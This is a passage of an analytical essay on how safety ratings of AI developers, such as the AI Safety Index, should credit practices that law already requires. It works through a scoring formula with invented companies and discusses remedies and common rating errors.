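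Full credit makes box-ticking easier, especially if the rule describes an activity rather than a result. Responsible Care's pollution code set a goal of "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A Chinese developer can meet the required pass rate by writing an easy bank of test questions, without making its model much safer. Voluntary practices have the same weakness, so withholding credit for required ones wouldn't solve it. It would be better to score results wherever the rater can measure them.

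### Present safety or a company's disposition

The right amount of credit depends on whether the rating measures how safe a developer's products are now or how the developer is likely to behave when nobody compels it. If it measures present safety, the rater should give full credit for a required practice once there is evidence that it works. If it measures likely voluntary behavior, the rater should give almost no credit for ordinary compliance, deduct heavily for a breach, and give the most credit for work beyond the legal minimum.

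The AI Safety Index measures both present safety and disposition. Its current harms domain is mostly about present safety. Its existential safety domain covers how well companies are preparing for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, which is largely a matter of disposition. A reviewer could reasonably give Alibaba Cloud full credit in the first domain for working labels and none in the second for obeying the law. But the institute averages the two grades, so a reader can't tell which kind of safety the overall score describes.

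The rating's purpose matters less for severe risks in China. No binding rule there explicitly covers them, so good tests deserve full credit under either purpose. In Europe and California, the two purposes now lead to different amounts of credit, because a practice that the law requires can protect the public while being weak evidence of the company's character.

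## Choosing a scoring rule and working it through

A rater can use one formula to give full, partial or no credit for a legally required practice by changing a single number. The formula makes it easy to see when the choice of number changes a ranking. Most of the work comes before the arithmetic, in deciding which rules are relevant to which indicators and what each company actually does.

### From a rule to a score

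The procedure has five steps:

1. Match each rule to the indicator it bears on.
2. Set the legal floor for each company on that indicator.
3. Score the company's practice on evidence.
4. Choose how much credit the required part earns.
5. Report the result along with the choices behind it.

Matching a rule to an indicator goes wrong when the two look alike but concern different actions. For example, the EU's code of practice calls for signatories to include a model's system prompt in the report they send to the AI Office. The AI Safety Index has an indicator that rewards publishing system prompts, so following the code does not guarantee a minimum score on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed the code, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither publishes the system prompts of its deployed models.

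The floor has to be on the same scale as the practice, because the rater will compare the two. Here is an invented scale for reporting severe incidents, with three laws placed roughly at the step each one comes closest to:

| Score | What the company does | Closest legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports nothing | (none) |
| 0.25 | Reports some severe incidents to a regulator, such as criminal misuse | China's Interim Measures |
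| 0.5 | Reports the main kinds of severe incident by a fixed deadline | California's SB 53 |
| 0.75 | Also sends updates and a final report | The EU's AI Act, if the rater measures compliance by the code of practice |
| 1 | Also tells the public | (none) |

The code's follow-up rules are fairly demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must send an update every four weeks until they resolve an incident, then a final report within 60 days.

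If several laws apply to the same product, the highest floor counts. A developer subject to both SB 53 and the AI Act would have a floor of 0.75 on this scale. A recommended standard or a code of practice can help set the floor when regulators use it to judge whether a developer has met a binding duty. Drafts and laws that haven't taken effect set no floor.

Raters also have to decide how to treat a law that nobody enforces yet. Carbon markets have the same problem, because a project shouldn't earn credits for cutting emissions that it had to cut anyway. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, which scores carbon-credit programmes, asks whether a programme accepts activities that an "existing and enforced" legal mandate requires. A rater who copied that wording would start the EU floor in August 2026, when enforcement began, rather than in August 2025, when the duties took effect. Either date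 is defensible if the rater treats every country's laws the same way.

The third step, scoring the practice, needs evidence about the company rather than the law. A rater can easily confuse a missing document with a breach, as California's whistleblower rules show. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, and monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, one of which is whether the company updates the employee within three months. On that point, OpenAI received 10, Google 2, and Anthropic and Meta 0.

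The zeros for Anthropic and Meta may only reflect missing information, because the institute gives 0 whenever it finds none, and a company can send monthly updates without mentioning them in a public policy. Taken literally, the zeros would mean that both companies were breaking Californian law, since the law's deadline is stricter than the index's. The rater should mark such a practice "unconfirmed" and calculate the total twice, once with it at zero and once at the legal floor. If the ranking is the same both times, the gap in the evidence doesn't matter much.

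### The formula

For each indicator, let *p* be the company's practice and *f* its legal floor, both between 0 and 1. Let *c* be the credit for required practice, with 1 for full credit and 0 for none. The score is:

**score = c × min(p, f) + (p − min(p, f))**

The term min(p, f) is the smaller of the two numbers, so it is the part of the practice that the law already requires. The formula multiplies that part by *c* and adds the rest of the practice at full value.

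Suppose a company's practice is 0.75 and its floor is 0.5, so the required part is 0.5 and the extra part is 0.25. The company scores 0.75 with full credit for the required part, 0.5 with half credit and 0.25 with none.

If the practice is only 0.25, the company falls short of its floor, and the whole practice counts as required. It scores 0.25 with full credit and 0 with none. When *c* is 0, a company that obeyed the law exactly would also score 0, so the formula alone can't distinguish it from a lawbreaker. The rater should therefore list proven breaches next to the score. The rater could subtract points for them instead, but then an allegation that later turned out to be false would have changed the total.

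### An invented example

The following companies and laws are invented. The rating has four equally weighted indicators:

| | Labelling | Incident reporting | Published framework | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, practice | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer A, legal floor | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer B, practice | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer B, legal floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

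The law requires everything A does and nothing B does. A's score is (1 + 0.5) × *c* ÷ 4, or 0.375*c*. B's score is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.25, whatever the value of *c*.

A leads only if 0.375*c* is greater than 0.25, so *c* must exceed two thirds. Half credit puts B first, and three-quarters credit puts A first. It would be hard to justify choosing one fraction over the other, so a published ranking of A and B should mention that the order changes at two thirds.

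The ranking also depends on the evidence for A's labels. If that evidence supported a labelling score of 0.75 instead of 1, A would need a *c* above 0.8 to lead. If it supported only 0.5, A could at best tie with B, and only with full credit. If nobody has checked the labels, A's score with full credit could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.375, so checking them is probably a better use of the rater's time than refining *c*.

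Only the last two indicators concern severe risks. A scores 0 on them and B scores 0.25, whatever the value of *c*. Any overall lead for A comes entirely from labelling and incident reporting.

### Choosing the credit

The value of *c* should be close to 1 if the rating measures present safety, and close to 0 if it measures what a company does without being compelled. A rater who expects laws to last longer than promises could even set *c* slightly above 1.

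The Climate Action Reserve, an American carbon-credit programme, uses a rule close to *c* = 0. According to rules reproduced by the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, it applies a legal requirement test and a performance standard test to separate "additional" projects from those that would have happened anyway. The rule suits carbon markets because buyers use credits to offset their own emissions, and a cut that the law already required does not offset them.

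A safety rating serves a different purpose. People who use a chatbot benefit from a compulsory safeguard even if it would have existed without the rating. The Reserve's second test also suggests a problem for raters who want to measure initiative. The formula would credit a company with initiative for doing something no law requires, even if it did so only because its customers insisted or all its competitors did the same.

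The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create reputational pressure by making companies' practices visible and comparable. That is a reason not to set *c* at 0 throughout such an index, because a company that ignores its legal duties would gain no points by starting to meet them, and the score would put no pressure on it to comply. With full credit, the company would gain a point for every point of improvement.

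### How a new law can lower a careful company's score

The main fault of giving no credit is that a company's score can fall sharply while its conduct stays the same. A third invented company, Developer C, has practices rated (0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75) on the same four indicators. No law requires any of these practices, so C scores 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625.

A legislature then passes a law that sets C's floors at (0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5). C already does everything the law requires, so its practices stay the same. But with *c* at 0, C gets credit only for what it does above the floors, which is 0.5 for labelling and 0.25 for dangerous-capability tests. C's score falls to 0.75 ÷ 4, or 0.1875.

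| | No credit (c = 0) | Half credit (c = 0.5) | Full credit (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| Developer B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Developer C before the law | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Developer C after the law | 0.188 | 0.406 | 0.625 |

C now ranks below B with no credit, although it does at least as much as B on every indicator and much more on three of them. Setting *c* above one seventh restores the correct order, but C still loses about a third of its score at half credit.

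The fault also makes it harder to follow a company over time. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators mostly the same between editions so that readers can see each company's progress. If it used a no-credit rule, readers couldn't tell from a falling score whether the company had become less careful or its government had passed a law.

### Testing three remedies

A rater could freeze the legal floors at a fixed date, use one floor for every company, or publish practice and initiative as separate scores. This table shows the results for the invented companies with *c* at 0:

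| Rule | A | B | C before the law | C after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own floor, updated as laws change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| Floors frozen before C's law | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| One floor for all, set by the strictest law | 0 | 0.125 before C's law, 0 after | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| Two scores (practice and initiative) | 0.375 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.625 and 0.188 |

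**A fixed reference date** protects C completely, because a law passed after that date doesn't affect anyone's floor. But it also gives companies that waited for the law credit for initiative. Suppose Developer D did nothing before C's law and then did exactly what the law required. D would score 0.4375, higher than B, even though everything B does is voluntary.

The choice of date also favours some countries. If the rule uses the law as it stood on 1 January 2025, incident reporting would count as required in China, where the duty dates from 2023, but as voluntary in the EU and California, where the duties came later. The problem grows as more laws take effect.

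Recording when each company adopted each practice would help. C would then keep its 0.625 because it acted before the law, and D would get nothing for catching up. But a rater can date a published document, such as Anthropic's safety framework, much more easily than an internal practice. A company founded after the law also cannot earn the early credit, so the rater might let that credit expire after a few years.

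**One common floor** gives the same conduct the same score everywhere. If the floor for each indicator is the strictest requirement in any of the laws, C stays ahead of B. But C's score falls from 0.375 to 0.063, and B's falls to 0 because of a law that doesn't apply to B. Nearly all the scores are then close to zero, which makes it hard to tell the companies apart.

Using the weakest law as the common floor instead has the opposite problem. No law requires anything of B, so the floor would be zero on every indicator and every practice would earn full credit, as it does when *c* = 1.

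A rater could also apply the same standard to every developer, regardless of what the law requires. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers grading scales based on absolute standards, so expectations don't vary with a company's size or location. This is a good way to compare conduct, but it doesn't show how much of that conduct was voluntary.

**Two separate scores** show what the company does and how much of it goes beyond the law. The practice score is the average of *p*, and the initiative score is the average of *p* − min(*p*, *f*). After the new law, C's practice score stays at 0.625 while its initiative score drops to 0.188, so a reader can see that only the law changed.

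The drawback is losing a single ranking. A leads B on practice but trails it on initiative, so journalists or buyers who want one winner will have to choose. The initiative score also still penalises companies under strict laws, because they have less room to go further. C's floors average 0.4375, leaving at most 0.5625 for initiative. C uses a third of that room (0.1875 ÷ 0.5625), while B uses a quarter of its room, so measuring initiative as a share of the available room puts C back in front. This adjustment becomes unreliable when the room is very small, because a trivial extra can then count as a large share.

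Of the three remedies, separate scores lose the least information. The original formula is simply a weighted average of the two:

**score = c × practice + (1 − c) × initiative**

For C after the law, half credit gives 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.1875, or 0.406, the same as before. Readers who have both scores can therefore choose their own *c*, which they couldn't do if the rater had started with a single combined score.

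### What to publish

A rater who needs a headline number can publish one, as long as both scores appear with it. The practice score is the safer headline, because it changes only when the company's conduct or the evidence for it changes. The report should also give the legal floors, the date of the laws used, the strength of the evidence and any proven breaches.

Guidance on composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number, supports publishing this detail. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warn that a badly constructed composite can mislead. They want its builders to be open about their judgements on weights and missing data, and to test whether the results hold under other choices. The OECD's guide makes this test a separate step, after weighting and aggregation.

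The rater can test a safety rating by recalculating the ranking with *c* at 0, 0.5 and 1, then scoring each unconfirmed practice at its lowest and highest plausible values. If two companies change places, the rater should report the value of *c* at which they do, or treat them as tied.

The weights should be tested in the same way. If labelling counted twice as much as each of the other indicators, A would score 0.5*c* and B would score 0.3. A would then lead when *c* is above 0.6 instead of two thirds, which is a small change. A rating of severe risks might leave out labelling and incident reporting, and that would remove A's lead altogether.

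### Common errors and which way they push a score

Some errors change the score only when the rater gives full credit, and others only when the rater gives none.

| Error | With full credit | With no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a law that the company didn't comply with | Too high | No change, but the rater misses a breach |
| Counting a code signature and the same legal duty twice | Too high for signatories | Too high for signatories, if the signature counts as voluntary |
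| Crediting content rules as tests for severe risk | Too high | Too high if the content test counts as voluntary |
| Using only the home country's law for a company that sells abroad | No change | Too high, because duties abroad look voluntary |
| Counting a law that isn't in force yet | No change | Too low |
| Treating a confidential document as a missing practice | Too low | Too low for anything above the legal floor |

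**Crediting a law without evidence of compliance** can reverse a ranking. If Developer A labelled nothing, its correct score with full credit would be 0.125, half of B's. A rater who assumed compliance would give A 0.375 and rank it first. The watermarking entries for Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index carry this risk because they cite only the law.

**Counting a signature twice** rewards a company for how it proves compliance as well as for complying. Suppose a rater adds a fifth indicator for signing the EU code, and two companies both behave exactly like Developer C, but only one signs. With full credit for signing, the signatory scores 0.70 and the other 0.50, although the same duties bind both. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for signing the code and also lists the code's measures as context for its indicators on dangerous-capability tests, safety frameworks and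 incident reporting. Reviewers could easily reward the same work in both places, although the institute doesn't tell them to. A rater could solve the problem by reporting who signed but leaving the signature indicator out of the total.

**Crediting content rules as severe-risk tests** mostly helps Chinese developers that have run only the content test for their filing. If a rater gave Developer A 0.5 for dangerous-capability tests because of a content test, A's score with full credit would rise from 0.375 to 0.5. The same mistake can also hurt a careful company, because a rater who thinks the Chinese content test sets a legal minimum for severe-risk testing would wrongly discount the company's tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons.

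**Using only the home country's law** counts compulsory work as initiative. Suppose a company with C's practices is based somewhere without AI laws but sells its model in a market where C's law applies. Its initiative score should be 0.188, but a rater who considers only its home country's law would give it 0.625. A Chinese or American developer that tests a systemic-risk model for the European market would benefit from this error. The opposite error is to apply a home country's law to a product it doesn't cover, such as a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs in Germany. The rater then sets the floor too high and gives voluntary safeguards in that product too little credit.

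Several of these errors can occur in one rating and partly cancel out. A Chinese developer might gain points for labels that nobody checked and lose points for safety documents that only its regulator has seen. Its total could look reasonable even though both entries were wrong. A rater should therefore correct each indicator separately rather than adjust the final score for the company's nationality.
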